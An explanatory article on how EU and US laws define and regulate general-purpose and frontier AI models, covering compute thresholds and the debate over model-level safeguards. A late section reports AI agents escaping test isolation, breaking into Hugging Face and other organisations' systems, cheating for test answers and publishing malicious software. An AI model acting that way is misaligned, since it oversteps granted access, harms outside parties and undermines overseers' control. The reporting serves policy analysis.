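# How Laws on General-Purpose and High-Capability AI Models Shape the Safeguards Required

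## General-purpose models, high-capability models and the laws that cover them

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. Since 2023, the European Union and several US states have passed laws that place duties on the developers of such models. The heaviest duties fall on developers of the most capable ones, often called frontier models. Earlier plans for AI law dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The newer laws address how developers test and protect the models themselves and decide whether to release them. They aim to secure safeguards, which are any measures that lower the risk from a model. Safeguards range from a chatbot's refusal to help build a weapon to a developer's decision to keep a model off the market.

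### The model and the product

Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A chatbot or coding assistant is a product that combines a model with other software. The EU AI Act makes this distinction in Recital 97, under which a model is a component and becomes an "AI system" only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A developer may sell access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to it, or may offer the weights for download. One model can therefore be part of thousands of products whose makers played no role in training it.

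Rules for systems apply to the company that offers the product, while rules for models apply to the developer of the underlying model. A developer that builds its own model into its own product must follow both. In practice, the same is true of many makers of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to European Commission guidance, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as a system because it usually has an interface.

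The EU AI Act's model duties begin when the developer places the model on the EU market, so they do not cover earlier research and prototyping. They also do not cover purely internal use if no product or service for others depends on it and it does not affect people's rights. This internal-use exemption does not apply to the most capable models.

### Why a law about intended uses had no place for them

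The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The Act sorts AI systems into four risk categories: prohibited, high-risk, transparency risks, and minimal to no risk (*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, 2026). A system's category depended heavily on its intended purpose, a concept typical of product safety law (Bertuzzi, 2025, *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*). This approach suits software with one job, because the provider can name the job and a regulator can judge how much harm would follow if the software did it badly.

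*General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) listed the reliance on intended purpose among the draft's shortcomings. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) explained that a general-purpose system has no particular purpose, and that its users can turn it to an indefinite number of ends with very different levels of risk. Its example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on OpenAI's model GPT-3. With the right prompts, players could bypass the game and use GPT-3's full capabilities, so a risk rating based on the game's purpose would have missed those other uses. Providers can also define a system's purpose themselves. Bertuzzi reported that by January 2025 some providers were trying to reduce their exposure by excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable use terms.

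The Commission's first draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) records that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed a category called "general purpose AI", and the European Parliament proposed another called "foundation model". According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 surprised European policymakers. The final Act kept its risk tiers and added a parallel set of rules for general-purpose AI.

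The Council's 2022 definition of general-purpose AI covered systems for "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition and translation. Uuk and colleagues thought it might include methods as simple as linear regression. They cited a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under that wording and another 13% were unsure. They considered four tests: how many tasks a system can do, how well it does them, how easily it adapts to new ones, and whether larger versions develop abilities that smaller ones lacked. All four had practical problems. Counting tasks, for instance, requires an agreed list, and the candidate lists ranged from 213 tasks in a benchmark for language models to 19,500 in a catalogue of occupations. The definition the European Commission now applies requires a model to show "significant generality" and competently perform "a wide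 range of distinct tasks", but the Act doesn't specify how many tasks.

A model comes under these laws because it is general-purpose, but the strictest duties depend on its capability. Governments have mostly defined the most capable models by comparison with existing ones. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and the AI Act's test for "high-impact capabilities" is similar. The threshold under such a definition rises as models improve, so a developer cannot tell in advance whether a new model will qualify. Legislators have therefore relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a measurable proxy for capability.

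### Where safeguards act

A developer can intervene at several points, from collecting data to monitoring the finished model in use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that combine several layers, such as a safety-trained model with input and output filters and a content monitor. It also warns of fundamental limits to safeguarding open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The table lists the main kinds of safeguard and what happens to each when a model's weights are released.

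| Where it acts | What the developer does | Once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes hazardous material before training | Persists, since the model never learned the material |
| Model behaviour | Trains the model to refuse dangerous requests | Persists at first, but users can train it away |
| Inputs and outputs | Runs separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers | Users can run the model without the filters |
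| User access | Limits who may use the model or its riskier functions | No longer possible |
| Weight security | Protects the weights from theft | No longer relevant |
| Monitoring | Watches for misuse and suspends accounts | The developer cannot see the use |
| Release decisions | Delays, restricts or withholds a model, or shuts it down | The developer cannot recall the copies |

Data filtering appears to be the most durable safeguard. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites recent studies in which models trained without hazardous material were far harder to retrain for harm than models patched after training, and filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. However, a user can still give the model the missing information through a search tool or a document. Researchers also do not yet know which training content produces which ability. *Open Problems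 in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies cost, filtering errors and the many languages of internet text as further difficulties. A legal duty to filter data would therefore be hard to write precisely.

Filters and monitoring are more routine. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which lists blocklists, custom classifiers (small models that label text as safe or unsafe), guards against malicious instructions hidden in inputs, and human review. Access limits have become more prominent in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself.

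Shutdown requirements have had the least success in legislation. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

### Executive order 14110 and the Seoul commitments

Two early measures supplied much of the vocabulary of the later laws. President Joe Biden signed the first, executive order 14110, on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defined "dual-use foundation models" as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform, or that someone could easily modify to perform, at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear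 weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous use, such as training it to refuse.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It told the Secretary of Commerce to make developers report three things:

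- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who held the weights, and the physical and digital security around them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and the measures taken in response

Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations in total, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Running continuously at that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

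These provisions let the government see a developer's safeguards without prescribing any. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but its compute threshold remained influential. CSIS calls the threshold the reference point for most US state bills and a benchmark for the negotiators of the EU AI Act.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) named 16 signatories, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, while CSIS puts the number at 20. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that sets out how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. Under the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, the company sets thresholds at which a risk would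 be intolerable, explains how its safeguards will keep the model below them, and checks how close the model has come to them. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That promise is stronger on paper than anything in the executive order, but each company chooses its own thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. There is no penalty for breaking the commitments. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the UK government's announcement but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Companies' performance since then has been patchy. CSIS cites a tracker of the commitments that gave Anthropic a B– and the other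 leading developers a C or worse.

### Timeline

- 1–2 November 2023: At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The UK government's text of the declaration contains no binding duties.
- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act entered into force. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates the start of its duties for general-purpose models to 2 August 2025, three weeks after the Commission published the accompanying Code of Practice.
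- September 2025: Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, a much lighter law than the bill he had vetoed a year earlier.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act. Legislators had dropped mandatory outside evaluation from the original bill, CSIS notes.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signed executive order 14409. It invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before they reach other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
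- July 2026: Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers.
- 2 August 2026: The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce their duties, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).
- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pact on internal controls and outside checks. Trump called it "morally binding", Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported.
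- Early December 2026: Three major proposals for federal regulation were in circulation in Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, the last a discussion draft. The publication Transformer described them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

Only some of these measures are binding in December 2026. The EU AI Act's model rules are in force, and California's SB 53 has been since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are law but take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026), and the Illinois audits begin in 2028. The three federal proposals have no legal force. The Seoul commitments and the review under order 14409 are voluntary, as is the White House accord, which creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Signing the EU's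 Code of Practice is also voluntary, but a company that declines must show by other means that it meets the Act's binding duties.

### From the wording of a law to a safeguard

CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found that they largely agree that developers should write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them. They differ much more on which models and harms they cover, so two laws with nearly the same duties can lead to different safeguards.

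Suppose a company with $300 million in annual revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. The model is above the EU's threshold for the strictest duties but below California's threshold, and the company's revenue is too low to meet California's revenue test. In the EU, the company must consider large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The US state laws concentrate on catastrophic risk, typically more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a larger company covered only by them could leave manipulation out of its framework. A law's duties determine whether a company must reduce a risk or only describe how it handles it. Checks such as audits, incident reports and fines affect how closely the company follows its written commitments.

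The law is only one influence on safeguards. OpenAI, for example, adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023, before any of these statutes existed.

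## The case for guardrails on the model, and the case against

Developers were writing safety frameworks before any statute required them to. Supporters of legislation therefore have to show that companies would do too little without it, and that regulating the model is better than regulating the products and people that use it.

### Why the duty might belong with the developer

A small number of models, most made in the United States and China, underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that a fault in one of these models can spread to every application that depends on it. The makers of those applications can rarely find such a fault, let alone repair it. If both claims are true, one repair by the developer costs less than thousands downstream, and the law should put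 the duty on the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a system that blackmails or defrauds its own users. A duty on users would be nearly useless in that case, because the tendency would come from training and the users would be the victims.

The best reply is that a model often lacks the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this point in 2024, in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*. The text of a phishing email is ordinary, and the malicious part is the attachment or linked web page, which the model never receives. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write emails. They would put the main defences where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. They allow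 a few exceptions, including child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a response posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts many of their points but argues that some measures work best at the model and others at the system or the place of use. The argument for guardrails on the model therefore survives in a narrower form, strong for rare, dangerous knowledge and for a model's own conduct, but weak for misuse that looks like everyday work.

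Developers also know what nobody else does about what went into the training data, which safety problems came up and how the model performed on internal tests, and they have models more capable than any they have released. Outsiders cannot easily reproduce this evidence, because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. Developers are also often the first to see misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. A duty to test and report has to fall on the developer if nobody else has the evidence.

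Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, but they may still not know enough. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge in a new model, and tests before release often fail to predict what happens afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers also have an incentive not to test thoroughly for misuse. A developer that tries hard to turn its own model into a hacking tool may succeed and have no way to prevent others from doing the same. It would then have to admit that it is knowingly releasing such a model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead this kind of testing. Their argument is compatible with a duty to disclose, but it counts against any law that treats the developer's own tests as conclusive.

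A third argument is that a developer has a commercial reason to protect its customers, who can leave, but much less reason to protect people who never chose to deal with it. Someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image, for example, is harmed by a product that somebody else bought. Where such harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, companies will spend less on preventing them than society would want. Economists call harm to third parties an externality, and a legal duty is one of the standard remedies.

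Liability is another remedy, and opponents of model rules say the law already provides it. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues that laws on fraud, civil rights and deceptive trade contain no exception for AI, and that governments should train and fund prosecutors to enforce them. Perault wrote for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Better enforcement would punish the fraudster but do little to change the developer's incentives. Whether a court would hold the developer liable is unclear, because the developer, the application builder, the deploying company and the user share responsibility.

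Competition makes the problem worse. If two companies are ready to release similar models and one spends three more months on testing, the other takes its customers. Each company can foresee this, so each has a reason to cut testing short even if both would prefer to be careful. A rule that binds both removes the disadvantage of being careful. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures without such a rule, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on whether voluntary measures last.

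But a rule binds only the companies it covers. a16z's *Who Regulates AI* warns that state laws on how models are built could weaken the United States in a global race, and in 2024 China already produced about a quarter of the world's notable models. This objection is stronger against a national law on what companies do inside their own laboratories than against a law on market access. The EU's duties, for example, apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Neither kind of law reaches a foreign developer that stays out of the market, and governments that distrust each other face the same temptation to cut corners as companies do.

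The last argument is that safeguards against irreversible harms have to be in place beforehand. Fines and compensation come too late for people killed by an engineered pathogen, and a developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Several developers followed this reasoning in 2025 and released models with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But the mere possibility of irreversible harm could justify almost any precaution, so the argument is incomplete without some estimate of how likely the harm is and how much the model contributes to it.

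### Why the model might be the wrong target

Narayanan and Kapoor judge restrictions by marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. They argued that information on creating pathogens was already on the internet, while obtaining the materials, growing the organisms and spreading them remained hard. On this view, restricting a model that adds little risk has drawbacks and offers little protection. Under a framework they helped to write, the marginal risk of open models was low for the automated search for software flaws but substantial for non-consensual intimate images.

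Answers like these go out of date. Bengio and colleagues describe a later competition in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. They also cite a developer's report from November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion. In biology, one recent model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, though experts still disagree about how much the need for equipment and materials limits novices. The choice of baseline also matters, because if regulators compare each model only with the previous one, a series of small increases in risk can pass the test while the total risk grows.

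a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* adopts marginal risk as its standard and maintains that AI adds no net risk in cybersecurity, because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. Bengio and colleagues consider that balance uncertain, partly because defenders in critical sectors need tools of assured quality and attackers do not. Yet the roadmap also proposes that a federal technical office test for dangerous national security capabilities, including the ability to evade human control. Even a leading opponent of development rules thus accepts that government should examine some models directly.

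Perault argues more broadly that law should regulate how people use AI rather than how developers build it. He writes that lawmakers did not regulate the protocols beneath the internet, and that the law of murder applies whatever the weapon, with no separate regime for making hammers. In his view, harm occurs when somebody uses a tool, and a rule about how developers build models does not change whether a criminal is liable. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a related tradition in safety engineering, in which engineers usually assess a system in its context of use, such as the roads, speed limits and weather a self-driving car will meet. Work on frontier models, the paper notes, mostly looks at dangers that do not depend on any one application.

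But rules on use can be the heavier burden. Ball and Ramakrishnan examined Texas's HB 1709, a bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have made developers, distributors and business users of AI write risk management plans and impact assessments wherever a system could materially affect a person's access to jobs, banking, insurance or other services. A company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write both, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Rules on use also require legislators to foresee the important uses of a general-purpose model, which few are equipped to do.

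Start-ups most often object to the fixed costs. A large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, as Perault says, and a start-up cannot, so rules meant to restrain the largest developers may protect them from competition. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the usual answer that a law aimed only at the models trained with the most computing power leaves smaller developers out, because training one costs at least tens of millions of dollars. That holds only while the threshold keeps up with falling computing prices. Critics of California's vetoed SB 1047 expected its threshold, a fixed number of operations, to cover many more models as computing became cheaper, and legislators amended the bill to cover only models that also cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

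Technical change can also defeat a rule in the other direction. Caputo (2025) writes that many early proposals assumed more computing power in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, yields more capable models at a roughly predictable rate, so regulators can watch the companies with the biggest runs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it has more time to work on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's definition. In a16z's podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, the firm's policy staff and one of its partners conclude that rules on development are easy to evade and likely to become obsolete. This is a much stronger argument against fixing technical details in a statute than against a general duty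 to assess and reduce severe risks, because that duty does not depend on how a developer trained the model.

Open research is a harder problem because the developer of an open-weight model may be unable to meet a duty to prevent misuse, and the safe course is then not to publish. On the podcast, the a16z speakers say that uncertainty about the law is already discouraging open releases. Fewer releases would hurt researchers outside the big companies, who use open-weight models to study capable systems. Broad restrictions could also slow the spread of defensive security tools. But developers lose safeguards and monitoring when they release a model openly, and no wording of a law fully satisfies both concerns. A law can limit the damage by reserving its strictest duties for the few models whose misuse could be catastrophic, but researchers most want to examine those same models.

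### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that both sides are right about each other's weaknesses. They propose a law that covers the company developing the models. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A covered company would answer for its risky activities as a whole, including those unrelated to the properties of a particular model.

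Some advocates of regulating the company rather than the model argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators concentrate on the drug itself because nothing the manufacturer does later is likely to make it more dangerous once it has left the factory. They supervise the bank because a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. Similarly, a foreign government might steal an AI developer's valuable training method, an insider might sabotage critical systems, or the company might quietly abolish an internal oversight body. On this view, a rule about models would address none of these risks. A compute threshold would also miss dozens of small models that work together, because each is too small to qualify. A law on the company could also cover a powerful model that the developer uses only in-house, for example to trade on financial markets.

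Spending is still an imperfect proxy. A law based on it would miss a company that built a dangerous model cheaply or modified someone else's open weights. The proposal depends on frontier development remaining expensive and concentrated in a few firms; Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten in the United States. The proposal also doesn't specify how strict the duties should be, so people who disagree about that could still agree on whom to cover. Ball has since worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and is now at OpenAI, which such a law would cover.

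### The evidence dilemma

Many of these disputes depend on facts that are still uncertain when legislators have to decide. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. The best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years and evidence of harm is slow to appear. Legislators may entrench a measure that is ineffective or harmful if they act early, but may leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

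More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which makes no policy recommendations and relies on evidence published before December 2025. Its evidence is uneven. Criminals' use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but there are no systematic figures on how common it is. AI has helped make cyberattacks faster and larger in scale, though a rise in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection. Models still invent facts and write faulty code, and they fail too often for many high-stakes settings. They also distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so a test can miss a dangerous ability.

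The findings on safeguards matter most for legislation. Attempts to get around safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still fairly often. One initiative collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers cannot yet offer the numerical assurances of safety that mature safety-critical industries often have to provide. Bengio and colleagues conclude that several imperfect layers of safeguards protect better than one. A law that accepted a single safeguard or passed test as proof of safety would have little scientific support.

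One response to the dilemma is to pass a law that produces evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, interprets California's SB 53 as such a law. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies gain powers to check their claims. If such a law is mistaken, the burden it imposes is modest because it dictates few particular safeguards. For the same reason, it offers limited protection to anyone harmed before the evidence leads to stronger rules, and the report, which supports this approach, says it should not be the final step.

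### When models under test entered real systems

Bengio and colleagues knew of no case in which a general-purpose AI system had carried out a real cyberattack from start to finish. They attributed this to the systems' inability to sustain long sequences of steps. That finding was out of date by July 2026.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents escaped a test environment that the company meant to isolate from the internet. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models there, with weaker safeguards than its products have. The agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, exchanged information through unapproved channels and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code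 repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Its investigators found that training had reinforced some forms of cheating, that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and that the company had not applied its usual protections to these tests. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. An internal team had noticed unintended internet access in late May, but the people leading the response to a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was.

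The incident clearly harmed an outsider, since Hugging Face had no part in the test. It also weakens the argument for regulating use alone, because the agents acted on their own, with no product, customer or malicious user involved. It only partly supports the case for a fix at the source. Training contributed to the agents' behaviour, but much of the failure was in isolation, monitoring and the handling of warnings, which are the company's responsibility whatever model it runs. That fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal better than a rule about model properties. The incident also supports the concern that caution is costly for a company with competitors. OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it described as significant cost, although it did so only after a breach.

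OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The company found a fourth incident in August. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

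In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions). It revised that view in September. Its fuller assessment found that the models had discounted evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly, although they had not tried to hide their actions or pursued goals of their own. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

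The affected organisations had not detected the intrusions, which supports the premise that outsiders depend on what developers find and disclose. But Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and its first explanation lasted less than two months. Even the developer, which knew more than anyone else, did not know enough, so these events support outside checks as much as they support duties on developers. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to investigate.

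Axios reported that Meta said its models also hacked real systems before deployment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers deliberately gave it internet access, so faulty isolation does not explain every case.

The OpenAI and Anthropic tests ran without the full safeguards of released products, so they are poor evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour, and Anthropic thinks it unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents involved no biological weapons and no known irreversible harm, so they do not test claims about either. They also have no bearing on whether compliance costs favour large firms or whether foreign rivals would ignore the rules. They do intensify the disagreement over open research. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable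 abilities soon, which makes unrestricted release look more dangerous. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which the agents had attacked, came to a different conclusion. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he argued that no company "working in secret" would solve AI safety and that every defender needs access to AI.

On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the leaders of the Senate, citing the incidents. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government instead of the companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further. The incidents most directly support the audits, since both companies missed or misread events in their own tests.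 They are weaker evidence that a government would write good standards. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, now calls the risks from frontier models "very much real" but considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate them. It suggests learning from the body that oversees American securities brokers, which draws on the industry's expertise.

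## How a law decides which models it covers

Legislators have used five kinds of test, often in combination, to decide which models a law covers: the computation used in training, what the model can do, the developer's revenue, the cost of training, and designation by an authority. Most of the laws start with training computation because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

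### Training compute

The EU has two thresholds for training compute. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn a text prompt into images or video. The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold. Its *Article 51* (European Commission, official text as amended to July 2026) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". The Act then classifies it as a model with systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 operations. All these figures are total operations used in training, although CSIS describes them as operations per second, which would measure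 hardware speed.

For many language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which makes six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is:

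6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The EU presumes that this model poses systemic risk, while California's law does not cover it. A model of the same size would reach California's threshold if trained on about 42 trillion tokens.

A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples assumes chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second running at half that speed. On those assumptions, 10,000 chips would take about twelve weeks to train the 400-billion-parameter model.

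Because the formula multiplies size by data, a small model can cross a threshold that a larger one does not. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 operations and put it above the general-purpose threshold. Another model had 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 operations and left it below the threshold.

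The Commission accepts compute estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used slightly more than 10^25. Outsiders have difficulty checking these estimates. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the problems of estimating compute for complex model designs and of verifying training runs, including undeclared ones.

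The general-purpose threshold is only indicative. A model above it is not general-purpose if it does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, and a model below it may qualify if it is unusually versatile. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* records that the Commission first proposed 10^22, then raised the threshold to 10^23 and added the condition about outputs. The Commission explained that its examples below 10^23 were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

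The table shows how many models were above each threshold. The counts come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of published models.

| Training compute | Legal effect | Models above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23, with the required type of output | Probably general-purpose in the EU | At least 201, and possibly 126 more (July 2025) |
| 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk in the EU | About 18 (May 2026) |
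| 10^26 | Frontier model in California, New York and Illinois | 3 (May 2026) |

The figures for the lowest threshold come from The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, and the other two rows follow CSIS. The three models above 10^26 were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all released in 2025. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so newer models may be missing and the true number is probably higher. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported more than 30 models above 10^25 in the same month, but it relied on a second-hand report.

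### What counts towards the total

Developers usually keep training a model after its first training run. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model that starts below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations can therefore cross it through later training, even after release, so its provider has to keep monitoring the total training compute.

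For the systemic-risk threshold, the provider counts all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including computation used to generate synthetic training data that is not public. If the provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments whose results it discarded, and the training of separate models that score the main model's answers. For the general-purpose threshold, the provider counts only the computation that directly changed the model's parameters.

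Narrow rules for counting compute make thresholds easier to avoid. Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that a rule that ignored discarded branches of training, for example, would let developers leave out much of the compute they had used. They would count all of a project's computation except work done only to reduce risks to society. The Commission's rule exempts less safety work. It excludes testing but counts training a model to refuse dangerous requests, because that training changes the parameters. A developer just below a threshold therefore has a slight reason to do less of this training, though it usually takes a small share of the total compute.

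The Commission considers a company that modifies another company's model to be a provider in its own right if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. A company that used 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the 400-billion-parameter model would therefore become a provider only if the original compute could not be known or estimated. It would then have the full duties for systemic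 risk. A modifier of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and data.

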